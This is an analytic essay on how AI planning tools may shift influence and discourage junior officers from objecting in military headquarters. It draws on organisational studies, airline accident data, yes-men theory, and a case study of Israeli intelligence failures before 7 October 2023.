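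Some American staffs may be under pressure to conform in this way. They could easily satisfy the anonymous official's rule that nobody may bring in a product they have not run through AI without changing how they work. An intelligence section could write its estimate by hand, have a model tidy the grammar and report that it used AI. The portal's supporters would count the estimate as a success, and whoever reviews staffing next year might conclude that the section needs one fewer analyst. An open objection would have been more uncomfortable, but it would have left a record that the section did not trust the tool.

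Quiet avoidance helped the Dutch officers but hurt the account managers, probably because of who had management's attention in each case. In the sales organisation, technologists were promoting the algorithm. At the police station, the data scientists stayed in their own building and left the explaining to the intelligence officers. A staff section that privately ignores an AI tool probably has more reason to worry if the tool's sponsor also briefs the commander.

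### Who can question a tool's assumptions?

Every analytic tool contains assumptions that someone might once have made by hand. A program that estimates march times may assume dry roads, and an officer who reads only the result will not see that assumption. *To Question or Accept?* (Anthony, 2018) offers a theory of when people look for such assumptions. Some groups engage in "questioning practices" and examine the tool's assumptions, while others engage in "accepting practices" and trust the output without examining them. Anthony argues that status differences affect how group members interact, and that these interactions shape which practices they adopt.

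Scarbrough and colleagues interpret the theory to mean that people need both relative status and relative expertise to scrutinise a tool. The captain who knows about the dry roads may lack the status to question the program, while the colonel who has that status may never have opened its settings. Unless they talk about the tool, the assumption goes unchallenged, although neither would have accepted it if they had shared what they knew.

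Anthony also spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021) examines "black boxing", or trusting a tool without understanding how it works. Although the groups worked for the same bank, they followed two distinct paths to validate their financial analyses. In *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, Matt Beane, a researcher who has worked with Anthony, described an arrangement from her research in which junior analysts pulled reports from the software and passed them to senior partners to interpret. This saved the partners time and reduced the risk of beginners' mistakes, but it kept the junior analysts from the difficult work that would have taught them the trade.

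A headquarters could easily divide its work in the same way, with captains running the tool and the operations officer deciding what the output means. This would respect rank and save time, but a few years later those captains would be majors who had never had to defend an estimate, and they would be poorly equipped to find the flaw in anyone else's.

The bankers in Anthony's (2018) *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* had no theory or physical mechanism against which to check their results. An engineer can load a bridge to see whether it holds, but nobody can test a company's value that way. Military planners can check a tool's fuel estimate against the next day's consumption, but its estimate of what an enemy general intends may never get a fair test. A staff depends heavily on its members' willingness to question each other about such estimates.

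An essay on how one group's use of technology changed over time reports that people leaving can trigger shifts in use. American officers commonly change posts every two or three years, so the captain who knows about the dry roads will soon leave, and the next one may learn only how to operate the tool.

### The nurses who phoned the doctors

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses had to pass a machine's warnings to physicians, who ranked above them in the hierarchy. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes the system, called Sepsis Watch. It scored emergency patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Specialist nurses watched the scores on a tablet and telephoned the physician in charge of any patient who seemed to be in danger. The physician decided what to do.

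The calls were awkward because a nurse from elsewhere in the hospital was telling a doctor what might be wrong with the doctor's own patient, and could not explain the model's warning. To make the calls work, the nurses read the patient's records beforehand so they could offer more than a score, and they learned when to call and how to phrase the warning. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mends the disruption that a new technology causes. A hospital can easily overlook it and conclude that the software works by itself.

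The nurses did not gain standing as the Dutch officers did. One difference is that physicians could examine the patient and form their own view, while the police managers had little to go on except the slide. People who pass on an AI's output may therefore gain the most influence where the recipient can't easily check it, though this is only tentative because the two cases differ in many other ways.

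A captain who takes a software warning to the operations officer is in much the same position as the nurses. The warning gives the captain a reason to speak up, but the captain also vouches for it by passing it on. After three false alarms, the operations officer may trust both the captain and the software less.

### Does taking instructions from software lower a person's status?

Some planning tools also assign work. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) tested how people see workers managed by an algorithm. They define status as the respect and admiration a person gets from others, and distinguish it from power, which is control over resources.

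In the first of five studies, 229 full-time American employees described their status at work and then imagined that an AI had replaced their human boss. They expected others to respect them less. In the second, people assessed remote jobs, and the prospect of lower status helped explain why they expected to feel worse in jobs run mainly by an algorithm. The third and fourth studies suggested that this loss of status happens because people assume an algorithm can manage only simple tasks, and so infer that anyone working under one does simple work. The loss of status also appeared in the last study, in which the researchers built a manager from GPT-3, an early language model, that gave participants instructions, feedback and payment for a brainstorming task.

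Jago and colleagues stress that the assumption can be false, since algorithms can handle very complex decisions. It may also be fading, because people have now seen models far more capable than GPT-3. The result covers management, so it does not show that a person loses status by taking advice from AI. In a headquarters, it would apply best to a section that receives its daily task list from software. Other staff might come to see the section's officers as clerks, even if their tasks were as hard as before. Visible rank may partly protect the officers, but no one has tested how much.

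### Who writes the prompts?

In the Dutch police, influence came from interpreting the output. With a language model, a staff officer can also gain influence earlier, by writing the instructions. A document on DVIDS, the American military's public media service, includes standing instructions for the model Claude in an intelligence practicum. Claude is to act as the full intelligence and operations staff of I Corps, an Army headquarters above the division level, with operations in a supporting role. The six questions it must ask before building a product include which priority intelligence requirements the commander has set and which areas the staff wants to watch, but none is about supplies.

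That is reasonable for an intelligence course. But if a staff used the same instructions to draft a whole plan, the plan would cover fuel only when somebody thought to add it. An officer writes such instructions once, and they affect every later answer, often without the other sections reading them. The accountants at Golden Triangle had a similar grievance, because nobody from the divisions had sat on the team that designed their database. The simplest precaution is to let every section read the standing instructions and propose changes.

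At Fort Polk, drafting from a transcript favored the plans officer's wording, and the section chiefs stayed important by finding the errors. The people who would once have written the first draft of an annex were probably most at risk of losing influence, though the three captains mention no complaints.

American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) goes much further and forecasts the end of traditional staff roles. The forecast is based partly on experiments at Marine Corps University, in which basic language models sped up staff estimates. The Dutch case gives reason to doubt it. Looking things up seems easy to automate, yet a job that had consisted of doing so became more influential after the algorithm arrived.

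Specialists usually have standing because they have information that others lack and know what it means. A tool that reads satellite images may give headquarters the information it once needed from the engineer captain at the river crossing. The captain may still know that last week's rain has softened the bank since the satellite passed, but others are less likely to ask if the commander thinks the image settles the matter. The captain's position is weakest if the tool is usually right, because colleagues will then get out of the habit of asking.

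### Officers whose specialty is AI

According to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), the US Army created 49B, a career field for officers who specialise in AI, on 31 October 2025. It planned to take applications from serving officers between 5 January and 6 February 2026. Selected officers were to change specialty by 1 October 2026 and complete the transition within the following year. Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that the Army did not say how many officers it expected in the first group, and no later figure appears to be public. If the timetable held, the first 49B officers have the title as of December 2026, but many are still in training.

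The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announces graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems for officers in the new field. It lists faster decisions for commanders, better logistics and support for robots among the purposes of their work. It does not mention advising a commander on when to distrust a system, which may be the most useful thing such an officer could do in a staff argument.

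In June 2025 the Army also commissioned executives from companies such as Meta and Palantir directly as lieutenant colonels in the reserves, to serve as senior advisers. Sampson (2026), in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*, reports that three more joined a year later. The executives immediately received a rank that most officers take well over a decade to reach. Older specialists have fared less well. In *Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Special Voluntary Transfer Incentive Program (VTIP)* (2026), the U.S. Army invites officers to transfer out of shrinking fields, including simulation operations, whose members run the Army's computer models of battle. The notice does not link the reductions to AI.

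How much standing the 49B officers gain will depend partly on where they work. The Army posted graduates of an earlier AI programme to a centre in Pittsburgh for 24 to 36 months, according to the U.S. Army's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates*. If 49B officers go to similar places, they will resemble the Dutch data scientists, and somebody else in each headquarters will explain the tools to the commander. If they join operational staffs, they could become the interpreters themselves. They would know the tools' faults better than anyone, but their careers would depend on the tools' success, much as the technologists' did in the sales organisation. Critics of Israel's Unit 8200 argue that a military organisation can give its engineers too much influence.

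It would also matter whom the AI officer works for. An AI officer under the chief of staff could help any section that asked. If the post belonged to the operations section, a logistics captain with a question about the model's fuel assumptions would have to ask the operations officer's own expert.

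## Why might junior officers stop objecting to a plan that AI supports?

A captain who thinks the fuel will arrive late still has to decide whether to say so. Some captains kept quiet long before any headquarters had a language model, partly because of rank deference, which means giving way to a senior's view because of their rank, regardless of its merits. An AI recommendation could make this silence more or less common.

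### How often do juniors keep quiet without AI?

Management researchers use the term "employee voice" for the ideas and concerns that people voluntarily raise at work. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues summarise Morrison's 2011 model, in which people weigh whether speaking up is safe and whether it will do any good. Rank affects both judgements. Some leaders take a suggestion as a challenge to their authority, and are then less likely to adopt it.

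The best numbers come from airline cockpits, where the captain commands and the first officer's duties include catching the captain's mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, studied 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had found to be at least partly the crew's fault. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) reports that the crews made 302 specific errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge somebody else's error. First officers made 54 of those 70. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents.

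First officers seem to find poor tactical decisions much harder to challenge than procedural errors. The NTSB documented a failure to challenge 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions, such as pressing on with an unstable approach to landing, and 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. It suggests that this is because a first officer who points out that the transponder is off is plainly right, while one who says the captain should abandon the landing may be wrong and may appear to be questioning the captain's authority. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions, the captain's error was a failure to act. When the captain fails to act, there is no obvious moment to speak up, and the first officer may wait in the hope that the captain will notice.

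Objecting to a military plan is much more like the landing than the transponder, because the captain who doubts the fuel is disputing a judgement. Often the problem is something the plan leaves out.

The board studied only accidents, so these figures leave out flights that a first officer saved by speaking up. The board also could not tell whether a silent first officer had missed the error or had seen it and said nothing. Familiarity may matter as well. Of the 16 accidents with usable records, 7 happened on the captain and first officer's first flight together. At four airlines the board checked for comparison, only about 3% to 11% of flights had a newly paired crew. Staff officers change posts often, so many headquarters have junior officers who have never before told their current superior that something is wrong.

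Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that includes teaching crews to monitor and challenge one another, but the problem persisted. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. In at least a third of those cases, the pilots had not applied the training's principles correctly. Just before a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order during a sudden change of wind and the first officer did not question it.

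*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), the best-known study of candour in the US Army, draws on conversations with scores of officers about the Army's mandatory requirements. At one point, these requirements would have taken 297 days to complete in a year with 256 training days. Officers admitted to reporting training and inspections that had not taken place. The people who received the reports often knew they were unreliable, and one officer described the practice as giving them "what they wanted". The study does not show that captains keep quiet in a war game, since an officer who thinks a form is pointless may still speak up when lives are at stake.

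But the same habit could make it harder to object to an AI-backed plan. One captain told Wong and Gerras about reporting for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing they would all break down if anyone ordered them to move. If a planning tool used that report to build an attack around the vehicles, the captain could object only by admitting that the report was false.

Career concerns add to the pressure not to object. Milburn (2021), in *Losing Small Wars*, argues that American officers profess mission command without practising it, partly because only their superiors evaluate them. He says this system "tends to reward caution and loyalty". Milburn, a Marine officer who led a special operations task force in Iraq, writes from experience and offers no measurements.

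### Three reasons for the same silence

Suppose the operations officer presents the night attack as an AI-backed plan and the logistics captain says nothing. The captain could have any of these reasons:

- **Belief.** The captain had doubts, but now thinks the model is probably right.
- **Fear.** The captain still thinks the plan is bad, but expects to pay for saying so.
- **Burden of proof.** The captain thinks the plan is bad and would say so, but has only a phone call and a hunch to set against a page of scores.

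Junior officers may stay silent because they believe the model, because they fear suffering for an objection, or because they lack proof that the plan is wrong. These silences look the same to a commander, but a secret ballot could partly tell them apart. A captain who believes the model would vote for the plan, and a frightened one would vote against it. A captain who lacks proof would probably vote against it too, but would also speak up if given two hours and a look at the model's inputs. The reason matters because a promise that nobody will suffer for objecting won't bring objections from a captain who has sincerely come to agree with the plan.

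### How sensible officers can talk themselves out of the right answer

Belief is the least obvious of the three reasons, because the officer who gives way may be reasoning correctly. Take two plans, A and B, that look equally good at the start. A model that identifies the better plan 80% of the time recommends A. An officer has separate evidence, of a kind that points to the better plan 70% of the time, and it favours B. The officer can combine the two by multiplying odds:

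odds that A is better = 1 × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of about 63%, so the officer should expect A to be the better plan and, if asked to choose, say A.

Now suppose a second officer has different evidence of the same quality, and it also favours B. This officer does the same sum and also says A. But if the two had put their evidence together, the sum would have been:

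odds that A is better = 1 × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.73

That is a probability of about 42%, so the staff should have chosen B. Both officers judged carefully and reported honestly, but they passed on their verdicts without the evidence behind them. Economists call this an information cascade. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that yes-men exist for much the same reason, because a person cannot ignore the information in a superior's instruction even when their own evidence contradicts it.

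The commander can add to the error by treating the two officers' agreement as two further pieces of evidence for A. The odds then come to about 22 to 1, or 96%, although the evidence that the people in the room have supports only 42%.

How much a staff loses this way depends on how many officers hold back evidence. With the same 80% model and 70% officers, and somebody to combine everything correctly, the chance of choosing the better plan would be:

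| Officers who share their own evidence | Chance of choosing the better plan |
|---|---|
| None, or one | 80% |
| Two | 83% |
| Four | 86% |
| Six | 89% |

In this case, one officer's silence makes no difference to the decision, because one such officer can never outweigh the model. Silence does harm only when several officers hold back, and none of them can know that the others have the same doubt. Two officers speaking up would help little, but six would cut the share of wrong choices from 20% to 11%.

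The arithmetic assumes that the officers know different things. If they and the model have all read the same fuel report, their doubts count once at most. The arithmetic also assumes that the officers' evidence is weaker than the model's, which is sometimes false. A captain who has just heard that two tankers broke down knows something the model doesn't, and anyone whose evidence is right more than 80% of the time should not defer to this model. With a better model, more officers would have to disagree before the staff should overrule it. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would take four officers, each with evidence that is right 70% of the time. Deferring would be right more often, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

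Evidence from medicine suggests that when several experts disagree with an AI, they are often right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool that looks for broken bones on the X-rays of children with a brittle-bone disease. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them (88%), mostly because the AI had missed a fracture. Staff officers assessing an enemy are probably less reliable than radiologists looking for fractures, so the share would probably be lower in a headquarters. The study also found that radiologists agreed with each other more when they used the AI. Their agreement score for whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is an improvement if the tool was correcting their mistakes, but radiologists who agree because they have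 all seen the same AI output no longer provide separate opinions.

Officers persuaded by the model can fix most of this by reporting their evidence along with their verdict, which takes no courage. An officer who says "I would go with A, but the road survey pointed to B" contradicts nobody and gives the commander the evidence needed for the second sum. This works best if officers speak before they hear everyone else agree.

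### Giving the commander the number the commander expects

Junior officers can fear the consequences of objecting even under a good-tempered commander. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that an ordinary evaluation system can produce conformity by itself. The argument concerns firms that judge workers subjectively, as armies judge officers.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model in plain terms. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as how long a river crossing will take, and has a rough estimate. A subordinate can work hard to get a better one. If nobody will learn the true answer, the boss can judge the subordinate's effort only by how close the two estimates are.

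This works as long as the subordinate has no idea what the boss thinks. The boss is also trying to estimate the truth, so the subordinate's best chance of landing near the boss's figure is to work hard and report honestly. It stops working when the subordinate learns something about the boss's opinion, because repeating that opinion then pays better. A simplified version of the result is:

report = k × (what the officer thinks the commander believes) + (1 − k) × (the officer's own estimate)

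Here k measures how well the officer knows the commander's view, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). Suppose an engineer captain's survey suggests 72 hours for the crossing and the commander privately expects 48. The captain reports 72 hours if k is 0, 60 if k is 0.5, and 48 if k is 1, at which point the report no longer reflects the survey. The commander then feels confirmed, having heard 48 from an expert.

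Bosses should therefore hide their opinions until the last moment. *Why Yes Men* points out that bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite, and suggests this is because their own bosses will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree. Prendergast finds that a firm may even do best to give up strong incentives, because they make employees less honest. In theory, a carefully designed contract can reward both effort and honesty, but an officer's evaluation is a superior's opinion, and nobody has designed it that carefully.

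AI could undo the commander's one defence, which is to keep preferences private. Suppose a colonel never reveals a preference but checks the staff's estimates against a model on GenAI.mil. A captain with access to the same model can ask it the evening before and learn roughly what number the colonel will have, so the colonel's discretion no longer helps. If the model's estimate is 55 hours, a captain who reports 57 looks competent, while one who reports 72 has to explain the difference. This is an inference from Prendergast's theory, and no study appears to have tested it. The match would also be imperfect, because two people who word a question differently can get different answers.

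The pressure to agree should be weakest where the outcome is soon known. Everyone will know within three days how long the crossing took, and a captain who said 72 hours may get credit for being right if someone remembers the estimate. An intelligence officer judging an enemy general's intentions has more reason to match the commander's model than a logistics officer forecasting fuel, because those intentions may never become known. Officers may also feel less pressure than the workers Prendergast describes, who care only about pay and effort, because officers have professional pride and friends in the battalions that will cross the river.

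### Who has to prove what?

An AI's recommendation may also change who gets blamed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in American experiments, lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable when the doctors had rejected an AI's recommendation. Many people had expected fear of lawsuits to make doctors more likely to ignore the AI.

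Doctors who face juries also made the decision, so the commander is a closer parallel to them than a captain, who won't be tried for doubting a decision matrix. If the operation failed, the commander would have to explain why the headquarters had overruled its own software. A captain who objects to an AI-backed plan asks the commander to take that risk. The captain may reasonably guess that the commander will refuse and that speaking up would do no good, which is the second consideration in Morrison's model.

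The closest thing to a military example of the third reason, the burden of proof, comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team of students on a course for theatre army staff officers. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the team realised thirty minutes into play. One member defended it anyway, saying "The machine said it was okay." According to the researchers, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

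Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. They also do not report anyone's rank or whether anyone kept quiet. The remark is interesting because it came after the team had found the flaw. The objection was a matter of fact, and the player replied that a machine had approved the plan. Planners normally have to show that their plan has enough trucks, but this player seemed to think that the doubters had to show that the machine was wrong.

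It is hard for a captain to prove an objection in a meeting. Experienced officers often object because of things they can't fully document, such as a road that always floods or a battalion that sounds tired on the radio. If a colleague made the plan, the captain can ask about the road, and the colleague may admit to not having thought of it. If the operations officer can say only that the model took roads into account, the captain has to find out how. That takes time and, as research on analytic tools suggests, enough standing to be allowed to question the tool. By then the meeting has moved on, and the captain has dropped the objection for lack of time to prove it, not out of agreement or any particular fear.

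### Might it be easier to contradict a machine than a colonel?

A model has no feelings to hurt and writes no evaluations, so junior officers might object more to an AI-backed plan than to a colonel's. Wang and colleagues ran experiments that support this. They asked 186 people, recruited through a Chinese online platform, to imagine workplaces such as an electronics factory where the boss had designed a confusing work process. Half were told the boss was a person, and half were told it was an AI system. Both bosses controlled workloads, appraisals and pay. On a nine-point scale, willingness to speak up averaged 7.13 with the AI and 6.70 with the human.

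A second experiment, with 198 people, found the same preference when the problem was a poor division of work, but not when it was a quarrel within the team. A third found that people expected an algorithm to treat them more fairly, which made them feel safer and so more willing to speak. Problems in military planning are mostly about the work rather than quarrels, which favours the hopeful view.

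However, these bosses were imaginary, and in the factory story the boss had asked for complaints. Participants also rated themselves quite willing to speak up to Chen Ming, but the failures the NTSB counted among first officers suggest that people speak up less in practice than these participants said they would. The larger difficulty is that Leaoid was the boss, whereas in a headquarters the machine only recommends, and the colonel still makes the decision and writes the junior officer's evaluation.

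AI might also embolden juniors by making them less reliant on their superiors. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) reports two experiments and two surveys in which employees who depended more on AI felt more powerful in dealing with their leaders and were more willing to speak up. The link was stronger under leaders who coach their staff, a kind of help that AI can partly replace. A captain who can check a fuel calculation without asking the operations officer may well feel bolder, but the operations officer has the same tool, and the study did not test what happens when the AI's recommendation matches the leader's view. Some tools also argue for the junior's position, though in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) seniors often discounted what the AI wrote.

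Some officers may enjoy contradicting the AI. Kim and Ryu, who explain "no-men" as well as yes-men, argue that when only you know how good your information is, defying an instruction can make others think it is very good. Finding a fault in the model's plan would be a low-risk way for an ambitious captain to look clever, since no colleague loses face. Officers would then object more often, though their objections would not necessarily be better.

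The section chiefs at Fort Polk seem to have had no trouble correcting AI drafts. But inverted phase lines and invented names are errors that nobody can defend once someone points them out. The captains do not describe anyone telling the commander that the main attack was in the wrong place, and the staff had chosen its location without AI.

People who distrust a machine do not always speak up, either. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. About a third belonged to a group that resisted the AI's alerts. This group had the strongest intention to override them and the least psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up in the team without being punished. The survey measured intentions at only one point in time, and fatigue from too many alerts mattered more than any other factor. Still, an officer in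 the same position might quietly work around the planning tool, as the account managers in the sales organisation tried to do, and leave the commander thinking that everyone agrees.

Nobody appears to have tested how junior officers respond to a senior's flawed plan with and without an AI's endorsement, an experiment that would settle the question. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft had a teammate but no superior to contradict. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) sets out a randomised study of about 2,000 consultants at a strategy firm, comparing an AI agent that collects their concerns with a survey led by people and with no formal channel. But telling an AI about concerns is different from contradicting it. The question is unsettled in medicine too. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes an imagined surgical team in 2030 whose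 members disagree about an AI's suggestion, and raises the question of how they should decide.

The most plausible explanation, which still needs testing, is that objecting becomes harder once a senior officer has endorsed the AI's recommendation. While the staff is still comparing options, a captain who says the model has the fuel wrong is criticizing only the software. Once the colonel has looked at the scores and said "I like this one", the same objection implies that the colonel is wrong too.

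## Did reliance on AI silence warnings in Israeli intelligence before October 2023?

Two former senior Israeli commanders believe that Unit 8200's focus on AI contributed to the disaster of 7 October 2023, partly by making it harder for junior analysts to raise warnings. Unit 8200 intercepts communications and conducts cyber operations for the Israeli army. On 7 October, about 5,000 gunmen from Hamas and other Palestinian groups crossed into Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. Junior analysts and border sentries had reported that Hamas was rehearsing, but their superiors had dismissed their reports.

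### From direct warnings to engineers

The case that reliance on AI silenced warnings comes mostly from a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously.

By their account, low-level analysts could once bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders. Two former senior military leaders called this the unit's "culture of warning". The unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when Brigadier General Yossi Sariel took command in February 2021. During an earlier sabbatical in the United States, he had written a book in which he predicted that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. After he took command, the unit reorganised around engineers.

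| Claim | Who told the Post |
|---|---|
| The unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining | Three people, rank not given |
| By October 2023, 60% of its employees worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier | One person, rank not given |
| An internal audit found that some AI systems for Arabic misunderstood key slang | Two former senior military leaders |
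| Senior commanders were not told whether a finding came from an algorithm or from people | Two former senior officials |
| An experienced analyst who had brought Hamas's invasion plans to light could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time | Two former senior military leaders |
| The focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise | Two former senior commanders |

None of these people gave their names, and the same two may account for several rows. The claim about the missed meeting matters most to whether warnings were silenced, but the Post does not give a date for the request or a reason for the delay, and nobody says that an algorithm had contradicted the analyst.

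The claim about unmarked findings is more detailed. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the daily reports for senior commanders did not separate predictions from human reporting. One of the officials said "everything was treated as the same" and doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew the difference. A commander reading these reports cannot tell whether to question an analyst or an engineer. But the reports dealt with potential targets for attack, so they are not evidence that a commander trusted a reassuring algorithm over an analyst who expected an invasion.

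The army told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim its use of AI endangers lives, and that the tools had made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the systems. Both replies concern bombing, and neither addresses whether analysts found it harder to warn. Sariel declined to comment, as did Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff who had appointed him.

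### An explanation with almost no AI in it

Three months before the Post's investigation, Hanauer and Connell (2024) explained the same failure differently in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, and drew heavily on Israeli and American press reports.

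The researchers mainly blame two decisions by leaders. Civilian leaders gave priority to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, so the intelligence agencies moved people and equipment away from Gaza. Defence and intelligence leaders also refused to question their belief that Hamas wanted calm and could not mount a large attack. The researchers also blame weak analytic procedures, a rigid hierarchy, and disregard for the women who served as sentries and analysts. They criticise reliance on technology, meaning intercepted communications and the sensors on the border wall, but their list of key reasons does not mention AI.

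In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to practise seizing Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. The drills resembled a 40-page Hamas plan that the army had obtained and code-named Jericho Wall. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel, told her the scenario was "completely imaginary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. She tried again in late September, and he postponed the discussion until after the festival of Sukkot. Hamas attacked on 7 October, the holiday at the end of the festival.

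She may be the analyst in the Post's story, though the two accounts do not match closely enough to be sure. The lieutenant colonel worked outside Unit 8200 and rejected her report because of what he believed about Hamas. He is not known to have cited any software.

The sentries, mostly young women who watched the border through cameras, had a similar experience. They saw people with maps studying the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell recount that a senior commander threatened to court-martial one sentry if she kept talking about "nonsense".

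### What each explanation predicts

If AI silenced the warnings, we would expect them to have failed to get through mainly inside Unit 8200, or wherever people weighed an algorithm's output against a person's judgement. If rank and a fixed belief about Hamas blocked them, the same failure should appear in most places, including those without any AI.

| What happened | Does the AI explanation predict it? | Does the belief-and-rank explanation predict it? |
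|---|---|---|
| An analyst could not see Unit 8200's top commanders in time | Yes | Yes |
| The unit cut its Arabic specialists | Yes | No |
| An officer outside the unit called a warning imaginary | No | Yes |
| Superiors dismissed sentries who reported what they had watched | No | Yes |
| The head of the army's devil's advocate office warned the intelligence chief in person, without effect | No | Yes, because of the belief |
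| Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973 | No | Yes |

The case in the last row is the closest to a test without AI. Before Egypt and Syria attacked together in 1973, Israeli military intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not attack alone. Analysts who disagreed could not get their views to the country's leaders. Hanauer and Connell quote the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, who blames "rigid hierarchy and discipline" for keeping any view but the official one inside the organisation.

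Hierarchy and belief would therefore probably have blocked most of the 2023 warnings even if Unit 8200 had not used AI. Jones and Geist Pinfold argue in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that part of the belief came from above the intelligence agencies, which deferred to the assumptions of the Prime Minister's Office.

AI could still have made things worse by reinforcing what commanders already wanted. Israel knew a great deal about Hamas's tunnels and rocket sites but little about its leaders' intentions. Hanauer and Connell attribute this to Israel's priorities, since much of the intelligence it collected in Gaza was for planning strikes. The software that Sariel championed made the search for targets much faster but was less suited to interpreting what people meant. One person told the Post that Hamas members often used the Arabic word for "watermelon" as code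 for a bomb, and that the system could not tell a coded call from one about fruit. A unit producing more targets than ever may have had trouble noticing that it understood Hamas less.

### Would a direct line to the top have helped?

The strongest remaining argument against AI is that the reorganisation closed a route around the hierarchy. How much harm that did depends on whether anyone at the top would have listened. In a simple model, a warning has to pass through several officers, each of whom forwards it with probability p, before it reaches a commander who acts on it with probability q:

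chance of action through the chain = p × p × p × q

chance of action through a direct meeting = q

Suppose there are three officers in the chain and each forwards half of such warnings. If the commander is fairly open-minded and q is 60%, the warning has a 7.5% chance through the chain and a 60% chance in a direct meeting. If the commander shares everyone else's belief about Hamas and q is 5%, the chances are 0.6% and 5%. Losing the direct route lowers the warning's chance by more than 50 percentage points in the first case and about 4 in the second.

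The devil's advocate's experience suggests that q was low. He wrote to senior officials on 21 and 26 September 2023, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and presented his case to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. But he argued from broad strategic changes. The officer in Unit 8200 had a captured plan and evidence of drills that matched it, which might have been more persuasive.

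Some of the people who could have acted on the Jericho Wall plan knew little about it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, learned that it existed only in late October 2023, after the war had begun, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*. Aides woke him at about 3:30 on the morning of the attack because of unusual activity in Gaza. He doubted that Hamas wanted calm and ordered intelligence to review its information, the first known such request from a senior leader, about three hours before the attack began. Had an analyst shown him the plan in September, he might have read that night's signs differently. A battalion commander who fought that day said even one hour's warning would have changed everything.

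So if AI caused the loss of direct access, that loss could have mattered a good deal. The two former leaders cited by the Post say AI did cause it, but a commander convinced that Hamas was harmless might have refused the same meeting for that reason alone.

### What the Israeli inquiries have found

The army's report of February 2025 supports the view that warnings did not reach the top. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reports that in the months before the attack, military intelligence had begun to suspect that Hamas's plan was a concrete basis for operations, but nobody told the directorate's senior officials. The army also admitted that it had not discussed the question "What if we are wrong?" in depth. It found that familiarity with Hamas's culture, religion, language and history had declined. This fits the Post's account of departing Arabic specialists, though the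 decline could have begun earlier or had other causes.

A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025) reports the panel's conclusion that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". A former special forces commander told Lappin that the army had grown too dependent on technology, but also that decades of centralised command had made it rigid.

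The panel noticed that the earlier inquiries had not examined how the army handled Jericho Wall at all (Fabian, 2025, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas*). The army appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine this within two months, but his inquiry was still under way in July 2026.

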